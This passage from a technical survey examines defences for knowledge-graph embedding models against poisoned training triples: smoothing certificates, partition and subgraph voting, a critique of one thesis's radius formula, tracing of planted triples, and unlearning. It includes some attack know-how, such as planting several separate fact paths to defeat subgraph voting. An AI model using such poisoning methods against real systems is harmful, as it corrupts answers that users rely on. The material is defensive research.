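A better explanation is that the certification test used milder noise. TuckER's certified triples have an average radius of 2.06σ, so the correct entity ranked first in at least 91% of their noisy runs on average. Across all test triples, the correct entity must then have ranked first in at least 23% of noisy runs. In the ranking test at noise scale 2, it did so in only 17.6%. The certification must therefore have used a noise scale below 2 or disturbed fewer vectors, which left little damage for the denoising to undo. Repeating the certification at scales 2 and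 5 would show whether this explanation is right.

The average radius also had little room to increase. With a certified accuracy of 0.253 and 1,000 trials, it could not exceed 0.253 × 2.46σ, or 0.62σ, and TuckER's was already 0.52σ.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of the average radius. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. With 1,000 trials per query, a model that is right in every trial on half of the queries and wrong in every trial on the rest has an average radius of 1.23σ. A model that is right in 90% of trials on every query has an average radius of 1.11σ, though most users would prefer it. The paper recommends reporting how p is distributed over the inputs instead.

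The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives no certified accuracies or radii.

### Which threats the radius matches

An operator can't judge whether a radius of 1.28σ is large enough without knowing how far the vectors are likely to move. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on certified robustness, calls for ways to put the size of certificates in context. The Bio-Ontology Research Group lists several causes of shifted vectors, of which rounding is the easiest to compare with a radius. Storing each number as one of 256 levels between −1 and 1 changes it by at most 0.0039. In a vector of 400 numbers, the total shift is at most 0.0039 × √400 = 0.078. A certificate with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9 covers shifts up to 0.128, so rounding the vector of the query's entity cannot change the majority answer.

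However, the operator would normally round every vector, and a certificate for Ben's vector alone does not cover that. Suppose the vectors for Ben, citizen_of, Italy and Turin can each move by up to ρ. The query point can then move by up to 2ρ and each candidate by up to ρ, so the distance between them can change by up to 3ρ. If Italy's distance grows by 3ρ and Turin's shrinks by 3ρ, the 1.41-unit gap between them falls by 6ρ. The answer is safe only if ρ is below 0.24, a third of the radius for Ben's vector alone.

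After updating a model from its existing vectors, an operator can also measure how far each vector has moved and recheck only the answers whose certificates no longer cover the change.

Certificates are less suited to tampering, since someone who can write to the server has no reason to keep the change small. Moving Ana's vector by 4 units is as easy as moving it by 0.4. With a certificate, the attacker would have to make a larger change, but the checksum described earlier would detect a change of any size with much less computation.

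### The cost of voting on every query

Certification is slow for large networks. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while a vote with 100 trials and no certificate took 0.15 seconds. Their procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 trials and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could prevent an answer by shifting an input until the vote is nearly even.

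Researchers have recently reduced the cost in several ways:

- **Replacing the noisy trials with a formula.** Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, calculate the effect of the noise on the model's output probabilities, which cuts the cost per image almost tenfold.
- **Predicting the radius.** *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the result of smoothing in a single pass, with real-time systems in mind.
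- **Accepting a weaker guarantee.** Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a quick check that they calibrate on a sample of typical inputs. On ImageNet it needed 51 passes per image instead of 2,000, and certified 56% of images instead of 70%.

The third saving is risky against a targeted attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only that the check wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs on average, and an attacker who cares about one query could choose one of those inputs.

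Voting over many trials is easier with KGE models because their scoring is simple. With vectors of 200 numbers, comparing one query with every entity in FB15k-237 takes about 2.9 million multiplications. A vote of 1,000 trials therefore takes 2.9 billion, which a graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second. On a graph with Wikidata's 120 million items, the same vote would take 24 trillion multiplications per query, too many for a busy service.

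Unlike images, link prediction queries come from a fixed list. FB15k-237 has about 6.9 million possible queries, counting both missing heads and missing tails. An operator can certify them all after each training run, or only the ones that matter. If the certificates come from smoothing, the service must still answer each query by a vote over noisy copies of the vectors, though it needs fewer copies than certification does. If the certificates use exact radii, the service can return the model's ordinary answer with no extra computation.

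### What it would take to count poisoned triples

These radii can't be converted into a number of poisoned triples, because a single triple can move a vector a long way or hardly at all. In the invented graph, the exact radius for Ana's citizenship is 0.71, but the false birthplace moves her vector by 4. The false answer, Italy, then also has a radius of 0.71, so a certificate computed on the poisoned model protects it as much as it would have protected the true answer.

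To turn a certified radius R into a guarantee about edited triples, a defender would need a bound L on how far retraining can move a vector for each edit. Then k edits cannot change the answer as long as k · L is less than R. In the earlier arithmetic, m true triples hold Ana's vector at (0, 0) and each planted triple pulls it towards (8, 0), so L is at most 8/m. With 100 true triples, L is 0.08 and the certificate covers eight edits. With four, L is 2 and the certificate doesn't cover even one edit. France would still stay first after that edit, because it moves Ana's vector in a safer direction than the worst case the radius has to allow for.

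Real training makes L much harder to find because it moves all the vectors. The defender would also have to fix the random seed, since a new seed changes every position. A crude bound is too loose to be useful. At a learning rate of 0.01, a planted triple and its corrupted copy together move Ana by at most 0.02 per pass in TransE. Over 1,000 passes, this bound allows Ana to move 20 units, more than twice the width of the invented graph, even without counting effects through other entities.

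Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe a more careful way to get such a bound. Throughout training, their program tracks a region that must contain the model's parameters, whichever training examples the attacker adds, removes or alters within the budget. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that this kind of analysis applies to any model trained by gradient steps and requires no change to the training procedure. KGE models are trained this way, but nobody seems to have tried the analysis on one. The difficulty is that each step's gradient depends on vectors that are already uncertain, so the region can grow until it allows every possible answer.

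Another possible approach is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single record noticeably changes the result. *A framework for differentially-private knowledge graph embeddings* adapts it to TransE and DistMult for graphs that mix confidential and unrestricted triples. To use it against poisoning, a defender would have to treat untrusted triples as confidential and accept any loss of accuracy from the added randomness.

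It may be easier to randomize the triples instead of the vectors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does this by taking a vote over models' answers on random parts of the graph. It describes the work of Song and colleagues as complementary because that work uses smoothing only to evaluate a defence, not as the defence itself.

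## Proving that a few poisoned triples cannot change an answer

A certificate against poisoning gives the number of triples an attacker could add or delete without changing an answer. The radii in the previous section cannot provide this number because they measure distances between vectors, but the defender can get it through voting. The defender trains many models on different parts of the graph and returns the answer that most of them give. The parts are arranged so that each edit reaches only a few models and can change only their votes.

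### One part for each triple

Levine and Feizi developed the simplest version for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). Applied to a knowledge graph, it would work like this:

1. A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number, assigns each triple to one of k parts.
2. The defender trains one KGE model on each part.
3. Each model votes for its top-ranked entity, and the service returns the entity with the most votes.

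An added or deleted triple changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models answer the query (Ana, citizen_of, ?), with 34 votes for France, 10 for Italy and 6 for Japan. The most damaging edit turns a vote for France into a vote for Italy, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

edits, rounded down. France survives 12 edits if the service breaks ties in its favour, and 11 if not. Replacing a triple counts as two edits, because the old and new triples may fall in different parts.

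The proof works for any KGE model under two conditions. First, the part of the training data a triple is assigned to must depend only on the triple itself. If the defender assigned triples to parts in rotation, inserting one would move every later triple to a different part. Second, training must be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data in each part and fixed the random seed for training on it.

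On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, they could certify half against only nine. Withstanding 500 edits takes at least 1,000 models, so each MNIST model trained on 60 digits or fewer. Sixty digits can be enough because any handwritten 7 helps a model recognise other 7s, but sixty triples about other people would reveal very little about Ana.

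A better voting method may not remove this limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to answer well, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Smaller gains are still possible. For example, Finite Aggregation, described in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gets larger certificates by using each example in several models.

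### Why the graph neural network results do not carry over

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to graph neural networks. Its defense, PGNNCert, divides a graph's links among 50 or 60 subgraphs in one of two ways. The edge-centric version hashes each link separately, so an attacker who adds a fake node with 30 links could affect 30 models. The node-centric version treats each link as two arrows and puts all the arrows that leave a node into the same subgraph. Nodes in these networks receive information only along incoming arrows, so a fake node affects one model however many links it has. But when the task is to classify nodes, changing a link between two existing nodes counts as two changes in this version.

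PGNNCert takes this division from AGNNCert, which Jiate Li and Binghui Wang presented at USENIX Security 2025. AGNNCert protects a trained network against changes to its input graph at prediction time, so it provides no guarantee against poisoned training data.

With 50 subgraphs, PGNNCert can cover up to 25 changes. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, accuracy fell only from 73% to 68%. However, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that PGNNCert's certificates against changed links are worse than those of a trivial defence, a classifier that ignores the links and uses only features taken from each Cora-ML paper's text. Changing the links cannot affect this classifier, and its accuracy is higher than PGNNCert's certified accuracy. When Gosch and colleagues split the links among more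 than about 50 parts, hardly any connections remained within each part.

A KGE model has no node features to rely on, because it learns every vector from triples. The vote-counting proof still applies to it, but the reported accuracy does not. Cora-ML has seven categories, whereas a link prediction model chooses among thousands of entities, so its votes can be spread much more widely. PGNNCert's other task, labelling a whole graph such as a molecule, has no counterpart in link prediction. The node-centric division also fails, because training on (Ben, born_in, Turin) changes the vectors of both Ben and Turin. A fake entity that is the tail of 30 triples with different heads could therefore affect 30 models.

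Gosch and colleagues propose that each model fill in its own part of the graph. A first network classifies the nodes from the few links it has, and a program then adds artificial links between nodes that probably share a category. This gave useful certificates on Cora-ML even when the graph was split into 800 parts. The method assumes that linked nodes tend to be of the same kind, which is not true of a relation such as born_in, and adding the links takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

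### Random subgraphs and their bounds

The defender can instead draw many random subgraphs, keeping each triple in each with probability p, the retention rate. A planted triple is then in the training data of about a fraction p of the models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that random sampling gives probabilistic bounds, whereas partitioning gives exact counts.

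Let p_A be the share of all possible subgraphs of the clean graph whose models answer A. If the attacker adds Δ triples, a subgraph misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^Δ. The subgraphs that miss them follow the same distribution as subgraphs of the clean graph, so a share p_A of their models still answers A. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other models. A's share after the attack is therefore at least

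(1 − p)^Δ · p_A

For deletions, the argument starts from the clean graph. A share (1 − p)^Δ of its subgraphs happen to lack all the triples that the attacker will delete, and these follow the same distribution as subgraphs of the attacked graph. At worst, all the models that disagree with A are among them. A's share after the attack is then at least

1 − (1 − p_A) / (1 − p)^Δ

If each model has one vote, A wins as long as its share of the votes stays above one half. With p = 0.1 and p_A = 0.92, five additions leave A with a share of at least 0.59 × 0.92 = 0.54. A sixth could lower it to 0.49, so the certificate covers up to five additions. With the same values, the second formula gives a certificate for up to 17 deletions.

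### Subgraph voting for link prediction

Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon*, applies this idea to TransE, RotatE and ComplEx. Guo trains 100 models on random subgraphs and recommends retention rates from 0.7 to 0.9. For each query, every model casts one vote for each of its ten top-ranked entities, and the entity with the most votes is the answer.

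The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The first two columns of figures are for the attack in *MaSS*, which plants a path of believable facts. The last column is for an adaptive attack that concentrates 50 edits on well-connected entities.

| Model | Undefended | Defended | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 92.3% | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| RotatE | 87.8% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| ComplEx | 89.5% | 9.1% | 15.2% |

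These reductions are large, and with 1,000 trials the sampling error is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 8.7% is 7.1% to 10.6%). However, the thesis does not report the defended models' MRR on a clean graph alongside these results, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. It also reports 97.1% detection on a cybersecurity graph with 50 poisoned triples, but the method returns answers and does not flag triples, and the thesis does not explain what counted as a detection.

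Training all 100 models took 18 hours on one graphics processor, or about 11 minutes per model. An average run on FB15k-237 took Song and colleagues about six hours, so Guo's graph or models were probably small. A query took 0.8 seconds on eight processors in parallel, which just meets a one-second deadline. If all eight are busy throughout, each query uses 6.4 processor-seconds, and a service with 100 queries a second would need 640 processors.

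### The radius formula fails for added triples

The thesis also gives a certified radius, which it says holds for any attack:

Δ* = log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) / (2 · |log(1 − p)|), rounded down

At p = 0.7 and p_A = 0.92 the result is 1, so no single edit should change the answer. This is correct for a deletion, because A keeps at least 1 − 0.08/0.3 = 0.73 of the votes. The formula is stricter than it needs to be, since a share above 0.85 is enough for one deletion.

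This does not hold for an added triple. A planted triple reaches 70% of the models, and the proof does not rule out that all of them switch to the attacker's answer. Answer A is then guaranteed only 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 of the votes. At a retention rate of one half or more, a model-independent proof cannot cover even one addition, however strongly the models agree.

Suppose the attacker plants Kyoto as Ana's birthplace in the invented graph, and the subgraphs differ only in which of her two birthplaces they keep. At p = 0.7, about 49% of the models train on both and answer Italy, as in the original worked example. About 21% train on only Lyon and answer France, 21% train on only Kyoto and answer Japan, and 9% train on neither. France had at least 70% of the votes before the attack, so one planted triple has changed the winner to Italy.

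The error comes from how the proof compares subgraphs before and after the attack. The main text uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and bounds it by |log(1 − p)| per edit. For an added triple, this bound holds in only one direction; the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the clean graph can never produce a subgraph containing the added triple. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it can reach every point from any starting point.

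The proof in the appendix of *The Deterministic Horizon* starts with a bound for noise added to an input, then presents the formula for triples as a simplification without deriving it. The appendix gives a tolerance of 5 to 15 edits for 100 models with retention rates of 0.7 to 0.9, but the main text calculates a tolerance of one edit. Under the formula, tolerating five edits at a retention rate of p = 0.7 would require a vote share of 0.999994, which 100 models cannot establish.

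The 92 votes out of 100 are also only a sample, so at 95% confidence the share over all possible subgraphs could be as low as 0.86. That is still enough to cover one deletion under the bound derived above, but the thesis's formula needs about 0.917, which would take 97 votes. At the 99.9% confidence that Song and colleagues used, the share could be as low as 0.80, which is too low to cover even one deletion.

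Most queries would not reach the required vote share. Even RotatE, which gave the most stable rankings, had an average share of 0.71, which gives a radius of zero for both additions and deletions. Guo acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover queries below the required share and that the robustness measured for them is uncertified.

### What may explain the measured drop

The fall in attack success is a measurement, so the error in the formula does not invalidate it. But the certificate's argument that many models never train on a planted triple cannot explain the fall. If all 50 edits in the adaptive attack were additions, the average model trained on 35 of them at p = 0.7, and practically every model trained on at least one.

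A likelier explanation is that random sampling breaks the planted paths. If a false citizenship depends on two planted facts, only 49% of the subgraphs contain both. If it depends on three, only 34% contain all three. Even if every model trained on a complete path gave the false answer, that answer would fall short of a majority. An attacker could respond by planting several separate paths to the same false answer. With three paths of two planted facts each, 87% of the subgraphs would contain at least one complete path. Testing that attack would show how much of the protection remains. Training a single model on a random 70% of the triples would also separate the effect of thinning the graph from the effect of voting.

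### When each model votes for ten entities

The bounds above assume one vote per model. In the thesis, each model votes for a list of ten entities, so as many as 19 entities could each appear on more than half of the lists, and an entity can get more than half and still not win. The invented graph has only nine entities, so every entity would get a vote from all 100 models. In a real graph, Belgium and Switzerland might often appear alongside France.

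The certificate must therefore compare the winner's share p_A with the runner-up's share p_B. The same reasoning as before gives two conditions:

- The answer survives Δ deletions if p_A − p_B > 1 − (1 − p)^Δ.
- It survives Δ additions if p_A − p_B > 1/(1 − p)^Δ − 1.

With p = 0.7 and p_A = 0.92, the guarantee covers a single deletion only if every other entity appears on fewer than 22% of the lists. The thesis's formula does not include the runner-up, so even its radius for deletions is unsafe under top-ten voting. The simplest correction is to count only each model's top-ranked entity as its vote. Vote shares would then fall or at best stay the same, because an entity cannot rank first more often than it ranks in the top ten.

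A defender could instead certify the list itself. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for recommender systems, which rank products for a user much as a KGE model ranks entities for a query. It trains many recommenders on random groups of users, lets each one vote for several products, and recommends the N products with the most votes. For a given number of fake users, it calculates how many products from a chosen set must stay on the list.

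In link prediction, the chosen set could be the ten entities on an analyst's shortlist, and the certificate might guarantee that seven of them remain, without identifying which seven. The set could also be a single entity, such as the correct drug for a disease, and the certificate would then guarantee that it stays on the list. Neither guarantee would rule out a decoy joining the list or outranking the right answer. Jia and colleagues designed the method for untargeted attacks and tested it on film ratings, so its accuracy on knowledge graphs is unknown.

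### When the graph may already be poisoned

The bounds so far start from a clean graph and cover what a future attacker could do. An operator who has just retrained instead wants to know whether a false triple already in the graph produced the current answer. Removing that triple would be a deletion, so the deletion bound applies.

Suppose that p = 0.7, that one triple in the graph may be false, and that 92% of the models answer Italy. About 30% of the models never trained on the suspect triple. Even if the 8% of models that give another answer are all in this group, 73% of the group still answers Italy. Training on the clean graph would therefore have produced the same answer.

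A service could therefore return an answer only when its share is above 0.85. One planted triple could then make the service withhold a correct answer, but could not make it return a false answer that the clean graph would not have produced. Protecting against two planted triples would require a threshold of 0.955. Both thresholds assume one vote per model and enough models to estimate the shares well. RotatE's average share of 0.71 suggests that such a service would decline many queries.

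An analyst who can look elsewhere may be much better off with no answer than with a false one. But the attacker can still easily block answers to chosen queries, and preventing that requires the stricter bound for additions.

### More protection means sparser training data

Lowering the retention rate increases the number of edits a certificate covers but leaves each model with fewer triples. The table shows this for FB15k-237, assuming one vote per model and a true vote share of 0.92 at every retention rate.

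| Retention rate | Triples per model | Triples per entity | Additions covered | Deletions covered | Thesis's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 244,900 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 190,500 | 13.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 136,100 | 9.4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 81,600 | 5.6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 27,200 | 1.9 | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 13,600 | 0.9 | 11 | 35 | 23 |

The share would fall below 0.92, because models trained on less data agree less. The best evidence of how accuracy changes with less data comes from *Dynamic Anticipation and Completion for Multi-Hop Reasoning over Sparse Knowledge Graph* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2020), which reports results for single models trained on random subsets of FB15k-237. The table gives their MRR.

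| Model | 10% of triples kept | 20% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.105 | 0.123 | 0.177 |
| DistMult | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.180 |
| ConvE | 0.245 | 0.261 | 0.313 |
| TuckER | 0.252 | 0.266 | 0.314 |

The smallest subset has about as many training triples as a model would get at p = 0.1. (The published total of 60,985 facts appears to include validation and test triples.) When the subset shrank from 50% to 10% of the triples, DistMult lost more than half of its MRR and TuckER lost only a fifth, so the choice of model matters a great deal. These figures are probably optimistic, because about a fifth of the entities lost all their triples and dropped out of the smallest graph, and the test included only queries with a missing tail.

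These results also limit how many answers a defender could certify. Averaged over all queries, the share of models that rank the correct entity first cannot exceed their average MRR. If that average is 0.252, as for TuckER, the correct answer can reach a vote share of 0.92 on at most 27% of queries. For TransE the limit is 11%. A vote over many such models might be more accurate than a single model, but nobody seems to have measured this for link prediction.

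Rare entities would do worst. At p = 0.1, an entity must appear in 24 triples for 92% of the models to train on at least one of them. The average entity in WN18RR appears in four to five. Each model would train on about 8,700 triples for 40,943 entities, so most entities would be missing from any one model. A model that handles sparse data better could help, since the proofs work for any model. *Look Globally and Reason* (Guan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) collects the useful paths of all entities of one type, so that a pattern found for Ben and Chie can also be used for Ana.

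Partitioning has the same conflict but takes less computation. Splitting FB15k-237 into ten parts also gives each model about 27,200 triples and covers at most five edits, but it requires ten models instead of 100 and involves no sampling error. To withstand the 100 facts that ROAR adds by default, a defender would need at least 200 parts, with about 1,360 triples in each.

A certificate holds up to a fixed number of edits across the whole graph, because the proof allows any triple to affect any answer. At a vote share of 0.92, a retention rate of 0.25 covers two additions. That is enough for many attacks on a single target, which use only one or two triples. But an attacker who plants one triple for each of 100 targets has made 100 edits, and all of them count toward the limit for every answer.

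### Dividing only the untrusted triples

Operators usually trust some triples more than others. Gosch and colleagues state the partition proof in a form that allows for this. Every model trains on all the data the defender knows to be clean, and the hash function divides only the rest.

Suppose an operator trusts 90% of FB15k-237 and divides the remaining 27,200 triples among 50 parts. Each model trains on the trusted triples plus one part, about 245,400 triples or 90% of the graph, and up to 25 edits to the untrusted triples cannot change the result of a unanimous vote. This largely removes the sparsity problem, but training takes much longer. At six hours per run, 50 models need about 300 hours on one graphics processor, whereas training 50 models on separate parts of the whole graph takes little more computation than training one ordinary model.

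The operator could also hash the source of an untrusted triple instead of the triple itself. All the triples from one account or document would then go to the same model, so a fabricated paper that yields 20 false triples would count as one edit. PORE similarly samples whole users, so a fake user counts once, however many products it rates. An attacker with many accounts would still count once per account.

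Both variants depend on correct labels. If a planted triple gets into the trusted set, it reaches every model and the certificate no longer applies.

The vote also does not distinguish true edits from false ones. If 25 planted triples cannot change an answer, neither can 25 true ones, so a correction from a new source may have no effect until the operator moves it into the trusted set. In cybersecurity, where the newest facts often matter most, this delay could do more harm than the attacks the vote prevents.

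## Removing the effect of poisoned triples from a deployed model

A certificate covers only a limited number of edits, so an operator also needs a plan for poisoned triples that get through. The response usually starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The operator then has to stop serving that answer, find the triples responsible, delete them, repair the vectors and check the result.

### Withholding the affected answers

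In the invented graph, the false birthplace in Kyoto has moved Ana to (4, 0), and the model gives Italy as her country of citizenship. Blocking that one query is not enough, because the model now also ranks Ana joint first with Ben for (?, citizen_of, Italy). It is safer to withhold every answer in which Ana is the subject of the query or ranks near the top of the list.

The operator could instead answer these queries with the previous model. If the attacker added the planted fact after that model was trained, the model won't have learned it, though it will also be missing legitimate recent facts.

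### Tracing a wrong answer to its triples

The deletion attacks described earlier look for the training triples that a prediction depends on, and a defender can use the same calculations to explain a wrong answer. For a prediction z and a training triple x, Bhardwaj and colleagues compare either feature vectors or gradients:

cos(f(z), f(x)) or cos(g(z), g(x))

Here f is the feature vector, which is −(h + r − t) for TransE, and g is the loss gradient from the influence function given earlier.

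A defender who knows the correct answer should start from that triple and look for the one whose feature vector has the lowest cosine with its own. For (Ana, citizen_of, France), the feature vector f is (−4, 0). The triple giving Ana's true birthplace, Lyon, has the same vector, so its cosine is 1. The Kyoto triple has the vector (4, 0), so its cosine is −1, which identifies it as the triple that counts against France. An attacker would instead delete the triple with the highest cosine.

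Starting from Italy reveals nothing here, because Italy fits Ana's shifted vector exactly and both its feature vector and its gradient are zero.

With squared distances and only Ana's vector free to move, the influence function estimates that deleting the Kyoto triple would change France's squared distance by −16 and deleting the Lyon triple would change it by +16. The actual changes are −16 and +48, so the estimates have the right signs but their sizes are unreliable.

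Rules give explanations that a reviewer can read. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, used their attack, CRIAGE, to find the most influential triples and describe them as rules. In one example, the model predicts that Princess Henriette is the parent of Violante Bavaria, mainly because the graph records Henriette's husband as Violante's father.

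The attacker planted Kyoto as Ana's birthplace, so a rule linking birthplace to citizenship leads to Japan and cannot explain why the model predicts Italy. If the attacker had planted Turin, the same rule would trace the prediction back to the false triple. Rules should therefore work best against path-based attacks such as *MaSS*.

### How reliable the tracing is

The deletion attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues also test how well each measure traces a prediction to the training triples behind it. The table shows the MRR of their 100 target predictions after retraining without the deleted triples. The MRR was 1.00 before the deletions, and a lower value afterwards means that the measure found a more important triple. The random deletions were chosen from triples about the same entities as the target predictions.

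| Model | WN18RR: random | Cosine of features | Influence function | FB15k-237: random | Cosine of features | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ConvE | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the sparse WN18RR, tracing a prediction back to the training triples behind it works well for DistMult and ComplEx. For ConvE, a deeper network, comparing features by cosine similarity does no better than random choice, but comparing gradients works. On the denser FB15k-237, no measure beats random choice by much, probably because each prediction depends on a group of triples.

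These results show how well the measures find support for correct predictions, which is a slightly different task from finding a planted triple. In the closest test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to detect wrong facts, with up to 55% accuracy. The methods in both studies search only among triples that share an entity with the prediction, so they would miss an attack that works through more distant entities.

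The defender has an advantage in the edit history, which these tests don't use. If last month's model gave the right answer, the defender can start with the edits made since then. With 30 daily snapshots, it takes about five runs to find the day the answer changed, by retraining on the middle snapshot and repeatedly halving the range. This assumes that the answer changed only once and not because of randomness in training, so borderline cases would need several seeds.

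### Why deleting the triple is not enough

Deleting a poisoned triple such as (Ana, born_in, Kyoto) from the database does not change any of the deployed model's vectors. Zhu, Li and Hu (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding Learning and Unlearning*, explain that a triple's influence is hard to measure and reverse because it is mixed up with the influence of other triples and the randomness of training.

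The damage also reaches other entities. The earlier arithmetic moved only Ana's vector, but if Kyoto's can move too and everything else stays fixed, the squared distances are smallest with Ana at (3.2, 0) and Kyoto at (6.4, 1). Kyoto is now 1.6 units from its old position, where it fitted the triples for Chie's birthplace and Kyoto's link to Japan. Restoring only Ana's vector would leave Kyoto in the wrong place.

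### Retraining and fine-tuning

Retraining from random vectors removes the effect of every triple that the operator has deleted from the graph. The operator can train on a snapshot taken before the attack, which loses all later facts, or on the current graph without the suspect triples, which keeps any poisoned triples that the tracing missed. A compromise is to train on the old snapshot plus only those later edits that someone has checked.

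Published retraining times range from minutes to hours. On FB15k-237, Song and colleagues needed six hours on average, while Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information*, retrained RotatE in 25 minutes. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, retrained TransE in four minutes on CoDEx-L, a Wikidata benchmark with about twice as many triples as FB15k-237.

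Fine-tuning continues training from the current vectors on the remaining triples. It works only if those triples move the damaged vectors back. The triple that records Lyon as Ana's birthplace would move her vector towards (0, 0), but if Kyoto had been her only recorded birthplace, no true triple would be left to move it.

*Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compared the two repairs over four rounds of deletions. The table shows TransE's MRR on the deleted and remaining triples for the datasets with the lower deletion rate.

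| Graph and round | Deleted: retrained | Deleted: fine-tuned | Remaining: retrained | Remaining: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, first | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.277 |
| FB15k-237, fourth | 0.201 | 0.224 | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| WN18RR, first | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.596 | 0.554 |
| WN18RR, fourth | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.648 | 0.429 |

Fine-tuning did not fully remove the deleted triples' effect in any case. It reduced accuracy little or not at all on FB15k-237, but on WN18RR accuracy on the remaining facts fell further with each round.

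### Continual training

Continual KGE methods update a model as its graph changes, but most are unsuitable for removing poisoned triples because they assume that the graph only grows. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Pons, Escolano and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem so that each snapshot contains all the triples of the one before. Existing methods mainly preserve old knowledge by limiting changes to existing vectors. After poisoning, this would also preserve the attacker's shift, and a method that froze old vectors would keep Ana at (4, 0) permanently.

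In *Updating Embeddings for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, Wewer, Lemmerich and Cochez (2021) handle deletions by alternating ordinary training with passes that use only the added and removed triples. They report good link prediction results in much less time than full retraining. But they judge quality by overall accuracy, which can stay high while one poisoned answer remains wrong.

*TIE* (2021), a method for graphs with dated facts, goes further and trains on deleted facts as false examples. For a deleted triple to which the model assigns probability q, it adds −log(1 − q) to the loss, so a triple with a probability of 90% adds 2.3 and one at 10% adds 0.1. This would push Ana directly away from Kyoto. It also makes mistakes in tracing more harmful, because the model would be trained to treat a wrongly deleted fact as false.

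### Unlearning methods

Unlearning methods edit a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if certain triples had never been in its training data. ZeroFisher, by Xiao and colleagues, uses the influence function to estimate how the vectors would change without the deleted triples, then applies that change to nearby entities and relations. To save time, it replaces the matrix of second derivatives with a simpler one and estimates gradients from changes in the loss.

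GraphDPO, by Liu and colleagues, trains the model to prefer a random, distant entity over the one in the deleted triple. It also retrains on neighbouring facts to protect them. It took 20% to 31% as long as fine-tuning.

ZeroFisher took 0.48 seconds on FB15k-237, compared with 1,508 seconds for retraining. However, in a test with 10% of the triples deleted, ZeroFisher lowered the MRR on those triples only from 0.517 to 0.488, while retraining lowered it to 0.325. Relative to retraining, about 85% of the deleted triples' effect on MRR therefore remained, and 61% of their effect on Hits@1.

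Fazel and colleagues retuned both methods to forget more and added their own method, Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU). The table shows TransE's MRR on FB15k-237 after they deleted 10% of the triples. "Effect left" is the share of the original gap from the retrained model that remains on the deleted triples.

| Repair | Deleted triples | Remaining triples | Test triples | Effect left | Effect returning later |
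|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.214 | 100% | – |
| Retraining | 0.221 | 0.293 | 0.214 | 0% | 0% |
| GraphDPO | 0.230 | 0.263 | 0.204 | 17% | 76% |
| ZeroFisher | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.186 | 7% | 129% |
| KAU | 0.227 | 0.284 | 0.214 | 12% | 38% |

ZeroFisher now forgot almost everything it should, but its test MRR fell by 13%. Its results also varied widely between seeds, with some runs forgetting very little and others forgetting too much.

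The last column shows what happened when Fazel and colleagues continued training on true triples that included none of the deleted ones. For each method, it gives the worst result from 48 training set-ups. Deleted facts came back, even after allowing for those that the retrained model predicted from the rest of the graph. An unlearning method removes a fact by moving the vectors of the fact's two entities, which makes other facts about those entities fit worse. Further training moves the vectors back to improve that fit, which also restores the deleted fact.

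KAU predicts this movement and looks for changes that will survive it. In a simplified model, the surviving share of a change is

σ / (λ + σ)

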